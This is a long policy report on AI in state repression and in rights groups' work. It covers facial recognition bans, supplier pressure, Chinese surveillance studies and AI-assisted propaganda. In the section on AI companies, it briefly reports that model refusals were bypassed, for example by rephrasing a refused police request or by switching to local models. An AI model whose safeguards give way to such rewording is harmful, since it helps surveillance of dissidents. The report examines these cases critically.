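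Whether using a translation model is such a compromise depends on what the campaign objects to. Georgians who oppose Polyface object to police identifying protesters by their faces. A lawyer who translates a court summons with a language model identifies nobody and has no power to fine anyone, so using the model is consistent with opposing Polyface. AlgorithmWatch exposed Polyface and lets its staff use generative AI. The interior ministry would gain little by pointing this out, because anyone can check the tender papers and video clips behind the investigation.

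Clearview AI built its face database by scraping billions of images from the internet, and many people oppose it because it did not ask the people in them for permission. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) makes the same complaint about the best-known chatbots and image generators. Amnesty argues that products trained on unlawfully scraped data violate privacy by design, and wants governments to prohibit them. A group that accepts this argument can't easily condemn Clearview for scraping while using ChatGPT to translate its leaflets.

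Switching to an open-weight model would not necessarily help, since Amnesty's analysis covers LLaMa and DeepSeek, which are open-weight. But Amnesty holds that many smaller language models, trained on narrower and often local data, do not depend on mass scraping, so a group could use one of those for translation if it exists in the right languages. Amnesty's definition also leaves out generative AI that is only a feature of a larger product. The proposed ban would therefore not cover a translation button in a word processor, even if the button runs on the same model as a chatbot that the ban does cover.

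Some campaigns target a supplier. Waging Nonviolence credits No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, with forcing the company to void a contract. An organisation that joined that campaign and paid for Copilot would be funding the company it opposed, whatever it used Copilot for.

Davidson reviewed ten case studies from Latin America, the Arab region and elsewhere, and thinks that using a technology and resisting it are "not mutually exclusive". In Brazil, Fogo Cruzado uses AI to test messages that might reduce public support for police violence in favelas, while Derechos Digitales campaigns on social media against facial recognition in Brazil and Chile. But these are separate organisations, so they don't show how doing both affects a single group's credibility. A fairly simple test would be to show people the same appeal against facial recognition,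 tell half of them that the group used AI to translate it, and compare how many in each half sign.

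## The case for restricting states and suppliers instead of matching them

Even with the best AI agent on the market, a rights group in Tbilisi would have no street cameras, no copy of the civil registry and no power to freeze a bank account. The Georgian state used all three against protesters like Nino, and an NGO can't buy them. Campaigners who argue from this imbalance would rather take powers, data and equipment away from the state than try to match it.

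Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) provides much of the material for this view. It covers facial recognition, spyware, mass interception of communications, copying data from people's phones, and social media monitoring. A rights group could imitate only the last, by reading public posts. Privacy International, a London charity, also holds that some surveillance technologies are so intrusive by design that nobody should use them, so distributing them more evenly would not help.

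The earlier example of a group with 10 units of capacity and a ministry with 1,000 also supports restriction. If the group triples its capacity, it gains 20 units, while a law that cut the ministry's capacity by a tenth would remove 100 and would also protect people who belong to no group. But the group can triple its capacity without anyone's permission, whereas it needs a parliament, a court or a company to reduce the ministry's. The case for restriction therefore depends on how often those bodies act and whether the state can get round them when they do.

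### A ban on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places. It makes exceptions for finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack and tracing suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act, and police normally need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use. Looser rules apply when police search recorded footage. People can use the ban to challenge the police in national courts, and the European Commission can take a government that breaks it to the EU's Court of Justice.

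Hungary tested the ban within weeks. Police there could previously use facial recognition only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Amendments in March 2025 extended it to all infractions, from jaywalking to attending a banned Pride march. Marchers risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee objected that the state could collect such fines as taxes without giving people an effective remedy.

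EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued in *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* that police could now film a marcher, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot, which the AI Act forbids. A Commission spokesperson was more guarded, saying that legality would depend on whether police searched live or recorded images, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

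That distinction seriously weakens the ban. The court in Tbilisi called Nino two and a half months after the protest, and a delay like that makes little difference to a police force that wants to punish people. Officers bound by the EU's ban could wait until a march ends and then search the recordings under only the looser rules. ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026) points to another gap, governments' broad exemptions for national security. The AI Act also exempts systems that a state uses exclusively for that purpose.

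Nearly 50 groups asked the Commission to act before Budapest Pride in June 2025. Facial recognition vans appeared at the Prides in Budapest and Pécs anyway, and the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. A year later ECNL wrote that Hungary's use of the technology "remains unchallenged".

An election then brought change that the Act had not. A new government took office in May 2026, and on 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the 2021 "child protection" law that lay behind the Pride ban. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that human rights advocates praised the vote but still see decisive gaps. The police got their wider powers to scan faces through amendments to other laws, including one on the facial image register, so removing the 2021 provisions may not end the scanning.

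The ban may still have done some good, since it gave opponents a specific article to cite and the Commission a reason to examine the law. But Hungary has independent NGOs and, as an EU member, is subject to the EU's courts. If a ban worked this slowly there, campaigners in Georgia, which is only a candidate for membership, can expect less from one.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can switch off a service much faster than a parliament can pass a law. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms of service already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft opened a review, and seven weeks after the report its president, Brad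 Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

Waging Nonviolence overstates the result when it says campaigners forced Microsoft to void a contract. Microsoft withdrew particular services but kept other Israeli government work, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit lost a supplier and some time but apparently kept the recordings.

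It helped the campaign that journalists could identify the supplier, that the customer was breaking the supplier's written rule, and that employees were willing to protest in public. Papillon, the Russian company behind Polyface, is unlikely to face any of this at home.

Governments can put pressure on suppliers too. Ronald Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, told a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee in March 2026 that the American government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for resisting its demands to use the company's systems in ways that crossed Anthropic's ethical limits. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government could do this. In his written remarks, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026), Deibert predicts people will remember the case mainly for showing companies the consequences of refusing.

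### Export controls and procurement bars

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sells certain goods abroad, or before it sells anything to a listed customer. In February 2024 the United States added Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects internet traffic, to its list of foreign companies, the Entity List, because Egypt's government had used the equipment to block news and target activists. That September, Sandvine said it would leave more than 50 countries it considered undemocratic, including Egypt, and in October the United States took it off the list.

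Sandvine's case shows how restricting a supplier can work, though its products were not AI systems. The company cared more about access to American technology than about its sales in Egypt, so the threat of losing that access changed what it sold and to whom. The same threat would have little effect on a company that buys its parts in China and sells to governments that Washington cannot influence.

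Deibert wants Canada to adopt export controls and restrict government purchases of spyware. Under President Biden, an executive order stopped American agencies from buying commercial spyware when the vendor's technology had created security or human rights risks, so a vendor that sold to dictators could lose the American government as a customer. The Treasury also imposed financial sanctions on spyware firms, and the State Department restricted visas for people involved in abuses. Canada joined a pledge in 2023 to regulate the industry, but Deibert told the subcommittee that it has done very little about it.

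A new government can reverse these restrictions after one election, even if campaigners spent years winning them. Under the Trump administration, the immigration enforcement agency ICE has signed contracts with spyware and facial recognition companies, and Deibert thinks this spending gives the companies a "seal of approval" that will help them sell to authoritarian governments.

Court rulings take longer but are harder to reverse. In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to Ghanem Al-Masarir, a dissident living in London, after finding evidence that someone had hacked his phones with Pegasus spyware and that he was later physically attacked. The Citizen Lab had first detected the hacking in 2018. Few victims get this far. In Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), Anstis and Michaelsen, who also worked on the proposals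 for AI companies below, attribute this to state immunity, the territorial limits of courts and governments' diplomatic interests.

### What campaigners want from AI companies

An AI company that runs its own model can ban a customer without waiting for a new law. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the cases that Pundyk and colleagues discuss, describes one early ban and one that came too late.

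In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the account to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had taken the later steps it advertises, such as infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into phones.

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant, the system was running on local models on the customer's own premises, so the ban had no effect on it. Bans help most while an abuser is still building a system. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein,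 also said that some users had moved to open-source models after its safeguards got in their way, as reported in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

Model refusals are also unreliable. Claude refused explicit profiling requests from units linked to Iran's security agencies, but it helped with many of the software tools they needed for surveillance. In a Chinese police case, rephrasing a refused request was enough to get help.

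Pundyk and colleagues base their proposals on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say companies should address abuses they are involved in, though no court enforces the principles. They want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a category of threat separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. Companies would report such cases in a standard format, because at present nobody can tell whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI sees as many as Anthropic does.

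They also want companies to warn the people whom abusers target. Google and Apple already notify users whom they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. An AI company may have no way to reach the exile in the dossier, who may never have had an account with it. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages their members can read.

To catch abuse earlier, they would have companies look for combinations of activity instead of obvious keywords. Someone who monitors social media accounts, works out where their owners are, infers their politics and lists their weaknesses may be building a file for a security service, even if each request looks harmless. Companies would also keep detailed records of incidents, including evidence of who was responsible, for lawsuits and criminal investigations, though what companies may lawfully keep varies by country.

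By 8 November none of the four companies had publicly replied, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*. AI providers already cooperate to some extent. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya, so a customer banned by one provider cannot always start again with another. But neither company can monitor a customer who switches to a downloaded model.

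### Can states simply buy elsewhere?

China and Russia have their own surveillance industries, which an EU ban or a protest at Microsoft does not reach. Restrictions may even push other governments to buy from Chinese or Russian vendors. Georgia bought Polyface from a Russian company, and several African governments have bought Chinese-built "smart city" systems.

Advocates of restriction can reply that most repressive governments buy this technology rather than make it. Georgia's interior ministry, for example, has had to keep going back to its supplier for Polyface. A city-wide camera network needs spare parts, software updates and often a loan, and each of these gives someone a chance to object. If campaigners can't influence the vendor, they can turn to the buyer's parliament, its auditors or a foreign lender. Even an unsuccessful campaign may make a system more expensive or delay it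 by a year, which matters to people who are protesting now.

AI is weakening part of this argument. A government without engineers used to need a surveillance company, which campaigners could name, sanction or sue. In Mali, a single consultant with a Claude subscription did the engineering, and the finished system needs no outside provider. The state still needed access to the mobile networks, and it would still need cameras to recognise faces in a street. Restrictions on physical equipment and on the databases needed to make a match will therefore probably stay effective longer than restrictions on software.

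### Does campaigning rule out adoption?

The two strategies compete for money but need different resources. Legal campaigns take lawyers, investigators and years of work, whereas a small group can start using an AI agent after a few days of training. They also suit different groups. An NGO in Brussels can petition the European Commission, but a monitor working secretly inside Belarus has no court or parliament that would listen, so urging it to campaign for a ban would be useless.

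For groups that can campaign, AI may make the work cheaper at little risk. Campaigns for restriction rely heavily on tender notices, draft laws, court rulings and company reports, most of which are public. AlgorithmWatch's rules let staff put public material into any tool. Under similar rules, a group too cautious to use AI on witness statements could still use it to search ten years of police contracts.

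The strategies do conflict over how closely AI companies should monitor their customers. To detect repression, a provider has to examine users' requests and store some of them, which makes activists afraid to use commercial models. An investigator who geolocates footage of soldiers and searches for their social media accounts would match part of the pattern that Pundyk and colleagues want companies to flag. Anthropic has also banned accounts that it linked to an opponent of a repressive state, the exiled Iranian group MEK. The accounts were using Claude to impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts.

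Activists and security services can both avoid this monitoring by using local or sealed models. Strict limits on open-weight models might make it harder to build a system like Mali's, but they would also take away the tools that Gladstein recommends to groups that distrust the providers. Anthropic's rules against use in Iran similarly bar Iranian dissidents as well as the security agencies, which opened 16 accounts anyway.

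## What AI adds to state surveillance

Police filmed demonstrations and paid informers long before they had AI, but they lacked the time to go through all the footage. An officer watching 500 hours of protest footage at normal speed would need about three months of working days, so most people in a large crowd could assume that nobody would identify them. With AI, that kind of search takes far less staff time. The claim that caution cedes ground starts from state gains like this one, and there has been at least one serious attempt to measure them for surveillance.

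### From a camera to a summons

A face search often produces several names. Suppose police compare a marcher's face with 3 million photographs in a civil registry, using a setting that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The search will return about three wrong people, plus the right one if the photographs are good enough. Other records might then show that one candidate is 80 years old, another lives at the far end of the country, and a third's phone was in a different town that evening. The remaining name comes with an address, so police can send a summons.

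Linked records matter about as much as cameras. In India, facial recognition data feeds into a national database of criminal records, according to CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*. During youth protests there over leaked exam papers, police vans with 360-degree cameras scanned the crowds and flagged matches in police databases, HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports. Russian police use facial recognition to stop people who joined past protests from joining new ones.

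Police can identify protesters even if they cover their faces. During China's 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced even people who had hidden their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), links this to the tools that Chinese police had added to their cameras since the 2010s, namely biometric databases and phone trackers, which work even when a face is covered.

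### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues tried to measure whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They took 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a leader to go, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, and counted what the police and other security agencies in each prefecture (a unit below the province) bought.

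When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Prefectures with the most unrest therefore end up with the most AI, so a simple comparison between places would be misleading because it would make AI look like a cause of unrest.

The economists needed something that pushed people towards unrest and had nothing to do with police budgets, and they chose the weather. Rain or thunder can keep protesters at home or make it harder to deploy officers, and extreme weather can create grievances of its own. They gave a statistical procedure 18 weather measures, combinations of them, and one further fact, whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, because weather makes little difference when nobody is ready to protest. The procedure picked out the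 combinations that best predicted local unrest. They could then ask whether the same push produced less unrest where the police already held more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

unrest = *a* × police AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × police AI) + factors specific to each place and quarter

Here "weather" means the amount of unrest expected from the weather. If police AI suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative. The estimates were about 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in "weather" raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the same increase raised unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

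Prefectures that had bought high-resolution cameras without much facial recognition saw no clear reduction in the effect of weather on unrest, while a larger stock of both together cut that effect by more than half. This suggests that the software makes the difference, not just the cameras. In average weather, however, prefectures with more of both had somewhat more unrest, probably because police buy the technology after unrest has occurred. The benefit to the state therefore appears only when the weather strongly favors unrest.

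To check whether well-run prefectures simply buy more technology and also keep better order, the economists repeated the test with AI bought by non-police bodies such as public banks, hospitals and schools. The estimated effect was about a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Past unrest and local leaders' career ambitions didn't explain the original result either.

I'd be wary of the exact size of the effect, but the finding itself looks sound.

 

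The economists ran the model with four sets of controls, and in two of them *c* was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5. They counted contracts, which doesn't show whether the systems were ever switched on. They also relied on news reports from a country that censors its media. They respond that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that protests, demands and threats all show a similar pattern even though some are more sensitive than others.

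They also don't claim that AI is yet the main thing keeping China stable. Police, courts and party officials kept order before any of these contracts were signed. AI may have replaced some of that work, since police forces that bought it hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

### What language models add

The contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied end in 2019, before police could buy useful language models. These models make text searchable by meaning, so they can pick out a post inviting friends to "take a walk" in the main square at six, which a keyword filter for "protest" would miss. An officer can also use a model to summarise a suspect's last thousand posts or turn interview notes into a draft case file.

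Ryan and colleagues, whose report HRF funded, describe how China is using such tools. Some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest. They rely mostly on state media, tenders and company documents, and warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate.

Shanghai's prosecutors are the best-documented case. Two academics had inside access to the 206 System, a case-handling program from the company iFlyTek, with data from 2018 to 2021. The system weighed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, in decisions about arrest, detention and bail. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how it had reached the recommendation. The city's prosecutors have since added language models to their case-handling tools. A prosecutor who disagrees with a model's recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and send a form up for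 approval.

Other examples rely on the agencies' own claims. Anhui province's system reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing routine cases, such as theft and dangerous driving, by 50 to 70 per cent. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, say their platform uses DeepSeek's model to analyse suspects' movements, and many other police bureaus made similar announcements in 2025.

Tenders and plans show only what officials want. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, asked for software that would detect crowds in real time and raise an alarm, without specifying what sort of crowd should trigger one. Software in Shenzhen's courts drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases, and the city wants to extend it to every kind of case. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city surveillance networks is still at an early stage.

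AI can do little to raise the conviction rate in Chinese criminal trials. In 2024, Chinese courts convicted 99.7 per cent of defendants and acquitted only 418 people. But a tool that halves the time prosecutors spend on each file could let them handle twice as many cases.

Language has partly protected some minorities from state surveillance. The Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, systems that gauge public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The stated aim is to monitor and control what people say in text, audio and video. The government is paying for this work itself because commercial models, which have little market in these languages, handle them too poorly. It also hopes to use the systems on speakers who live abroad. Some of the protection remains, since Chinese platforms still need people to review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan.

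Governments elsewhere are also using AI to sort large amounts of text. CIVICUS reports that in March 2025 the US State Department announced Catch and Revoke, which uses AI to search social media and news for grounds to cancel the visas of students active in pro-Palestinian protests. The Malian system that Anthropic exposed applies a similar approach to phone records.

### Protests outside China

Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) takes its country examples of authoritarian facial recognition from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. In Brazil, the technology has spread quickly and without much debate. O Panóptico, a local monitoring project, has counted 535 facial recognition projects that may cover 97 million people. The country's data protection law exempts policing. In Britain, police planned to use live facial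 recognition at protests on 16 May 2026, although Parliament had never explicitly authorised it, according to Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026).

The consequences of a match depend on the courts. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found prosecutors on four continents using material from protest surveillance as evidence. Police often gather it in secret and present it misleadingly, and material that would help the defendant can disappear. Defendants struggle to challenge evidence whose origin they don't know.

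AI matters less where the state uses more force. In Pakistan-administered Kashmir, dozens of people have reportedly died in a crackdown on protests over election rules. Pakistan is also expanding its surveillance, and Islamabad already has facial recognition cameras, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13*. A better camera network would help police find the survivors, but cameras are hardly the reason people are afraid.

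### What African governments have bought

Published figures for African spending on surveillance differ, partly because they measure different things. The African Digital Rights Network, a group of researchers and activists, reported a total of $2 billion for Chinese-built systems in 11 countries. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) carries the network's own summary, which includes a footnote that most retellings omit. The footnote explains that the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine, so the $2 billion is a minimum for nine countries. Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay* (2026) gives the same report's total as $2.1 billion.

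Three countries account for more than half of the spending: Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million). CIVICUS, citing an earlier report by the same network, gives more than $350 million each for Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia. The figure for Zambia, which was also among the 11 countries, is hard to reconcile with Kenya's third place. Zambia may be one of the two countries without a figure, or the reports may have counted different systems.

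*African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) gives an older and apparently larger figure. It covers digital surveillance in general in five countries, and includes contracts with American, British, European and Israeli companies as well as Chinese ones, so it would be a mistake to add it to the $2 billion or read the two as a trend.

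Chinese loans help poorer governments afford these systems. A $250 million loan from China's Eximbank might require the borrower to buy cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE, according to Semafor. Chinese police purchases may also have helped create the products. Beraja and colleagues found that companies were about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest.

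The evidence of political use is weaker than the evidence of spending. In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras where the opposition is concentrated, and in Zimbabwe, government critics fear that police use facial recognition to target them. Biometric Update's *Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that almost none of the countries has a dedicated law on these systems, so a citizen who suspects misuse has few ways to confirm it.

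### Errors and idle systems

Facial recognition misidentifies some groups more often than others. A law professor told CIVICUS that the systems had misidentified several people in Brazil, especially people of colour. But errors restrain a repressive state less than one might hope. In Xinjiang, early versions of a policing platform wrongly labelled some people high-risk, and officers had orders to follow it without question. If courts don't demand proof, police can arrest the wrong people and keep using the system with few consequences.

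Poor data is a more practical obstacle. Collecting images is easier than combining them with other departments' records in time to act on them, a problem that Ryan and colleagues say Chinese officials are still trying to solve. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had spotted a fugitive and officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. But the police chose which case to publicize, and nobody has published the number of alerts that produced no result.

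Some systems may never work, like the FSB's abandoned chatbot. The African researchers found no compelling evidence that smart cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime. The cameras may still be useful against dissidents, because police need only one face and a list of frequently visited places to follow a known opposition leader, whereas to prevent a robbery they have to guess who will commit it and where.

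### Do cameras keep people at home?

Most of the evidence for a chilling effect comes from people describing their fears. In CIVICUS's survey of civil society groups, 56 per cent worried about AI surveillance online and 50 per cent about surveillance in public spaces. Spring NGO, a disability rights group in Pakistan, said that knowing about AI monitoring can reduce turnout at its events. Jalal Abukhater of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, said people in Gaza were terrified of using WhatsApp because Israel's systems might treat a message as proof of guilt.

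These accounts are plausible, but worried people don't always withdraw, as the turnout at Budapest Pride showed. Surveys of active groups may also understate the effect, because people who have already given up are unlikely to answer them.

The Chinese study comes closer to measuring behaviour, but it can't separate fear from other causes. Unrest might have fallen because people stayed at home, because police had already detained the organisers, or because officers reached a gathering before it grew. People who believe a camera can recognise them may stay away from protests even if it can't, so a ministry gains something from exaggerating what it has bought. Campaigners who repeat a vendor's claims without checking them may be helping the ministry.

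### Which of these harms could defenders' AI offset?

Defenders could do most to offset the state's advantage when preparing cases. Ryan and colleagues note that China promotes AI for prosecutors and courts but makes no comparable effort for defence lawyers. The same gap could open in other countries. A lawyer with 200 clients fined over the same protest could use a model to draft appeals, compare the police statements and find officers who described two different people in identical words. If the files were sensitive, the model would have to run locally. This only helps where judges sometimes rule against the police, and no model can analyse footage that the police have withheld or deleted.

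AI gives defenders more modest protection against the sorting of posts. A group could have a model read its members' public posts as a police analyst would and flag those that reveal where someone lives or who attended a meeting, so that members could delete them. However, police may already have copies, and deleting public posts does not protect private messages that a platform hands over.

Better minority-language models would help both rights groups and repressive states. A Uyghur group abroad could translate testimony that few of its volunteers can read, and the Chinese police could read more Uyghur conversations. The group can't protect those conversations by refusing to use such models, because the state is already paying for its own.

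Identification in the street is much harder to counter. Defenders can blur faces in the footage they publish, which removes one source of images, but the police have their own cameras. Wearing a mask at a protest is an offence in Georgia, and in China masks didn't stop police from tracing people. AI could help a group work out from tenders and technical manuals what a camera system can do, so that people can judge the risk before they march. But once they're on film, their lawyers' software doesn't affect whether the police can identify them.

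This harm therefore affects more cautious and less cautious groups about equally, and any remedy has to come from limits on the police. In one case before the Delhi High Court and another before the Supreme Court, Indian activists are asking judges to declare the surveillance of the youth protests unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data.

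## What AI adds to propaganda and harassment

A court summons has little force against a critic who has moved abroad, so repressive states also try to discredit, frighten or drown out such critics. AI could help influence operations publish more, make each item more persuasive, or choose targets and tailor material to each one. There is good evidence that it increases output, but little sign so far that it makes individual articles more persuasive. Targeting seems to matter more when a state harasses one person than when it tries to sway a whole country.

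### A fake news site in Washington

DC Weekly passed for an American news site, with a professional design and invented journalists, until the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. The operators used it to plant fabricated stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. Most of the site was ordinary news copied from elsewhere, which probably helped the planted stories look credible.

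Until September 2023 the operators copied this news almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. They exposed their use of the model by publishing some of its notes, including one about the cynical tone they had requested in the prompt.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 articles from before and after the switch and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published much less in the two months just before the switch, so they used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the change. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the operators hiring more people.

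To measure the range of topics, they had software estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

*p* is a topic's share of the article, and the sum is over all topics. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and an article that covers several topics scores higher. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But the score measures how mixed each article is, not the range of subjects the site covers, since a thousand single-topic articles on different subjects would average 0.

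The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. Before they began using the model, the operators could copy only outlets that already shared their slant. Afterwards they could take a story from almost anywhere, translate it if necessary, and have the model add the slant. Guns and crime also became much more prominent, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

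They then surveyed 880 US adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Respondents rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5, and the site's credibility on a similar scale. Reading either kind of article made people agree more with its main claim. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the site seemed equally credible in both periods.

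The AI versions were compared with text that the operators had stolen from other outlets, so matching it was notable. But the survey used only ten articles from each period and could have missed a modest difference, and today's models write far better than the one the operators used in 2023. The respondents had also agreed to read the articles, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention.

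### "Cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly wanted help polishing status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI, like any provider, could read the chats.

According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI therefore estimates that at least hundreds of staff across China run thousands of fake accounts. The user listed more than 100 tactics and more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams also used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork. They seem to have relied mainly on local models, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm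 the user's account.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, accusations of far-right sympathies, and emails to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that was plainly about the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead, apparently without ChatGPT.

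The campaign reached almost nobody. OpenAI searched for the hashtag named in the report and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Most of the posts on X had no likes or replies. No YouTube video from the campaign had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, so some posts with larger audiences may have disappeared. But the user also reported poor results for other work. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments.

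### What the operators did to individual dissidents

The same reports describe a more effective tactic. The operators said they had provoked Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X, into arguing with them and had then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI looked in late November 2025, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts using his photograph. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent the complaints.

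In August 2023, obituaries for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive, spread online with photographs of his supposed gravestone. Voice of America reported the hoax that October, and the ChatGPT user later said it was the operators' work. The operators had also set up a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents.

Some of the harassment took place offline. Police might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if local people had made them. In another case, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

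The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. People who write reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, and Hui Bo was still posting at the end of November. But OpenAI found public evidence that matched several of the claims, and it's hard to see why the user would invent only the rest.

Little of this depended on AI. The hoax about Jie predates both language models named above, and most of the tactics relied more on patient staff than on software. The clearest exception was the AI-generated "screenshots" that operators sometimes attached to their false complaints. AI probably helped most by letting operators follow and answer exiles in languages the operators didn't know.

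States can also pressure exiles through their families. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries, and half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*. AI might help officials identify the protester faster, but the threat comes from the officials' power over the family.

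### AI-made smears

A fabricated video of an activist can do damage with few viewers if they include the activist's donors, colleagues or parents. A low view count is therefore less reassuring when the aim is to smear someone than when it is to change public opinion.

In September 2025 the Campaign for Uyghurs, a group in the United States, condemned a deepfake video (a realistic fake made with AI) of its founder, Rushan Abbas, and blamed the Chinese government for it. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, a paper for ECNL, treat the video as part of a long campaign against Uyghurs abroad. They also argue that such attacks fall hardest on women, often through sexual images. They cite research in which 40 per cent of women journalists who had faced digital threats or harassment said they had since stopped reporting certain stories. That figure covers threats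 of every kind, so AI can't account for all of it.

In *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*, Reporters Without Borders identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. This is surely an undercount, but the figure doesn't separate attacks by governments from those by scammers impersonating newsreaders.

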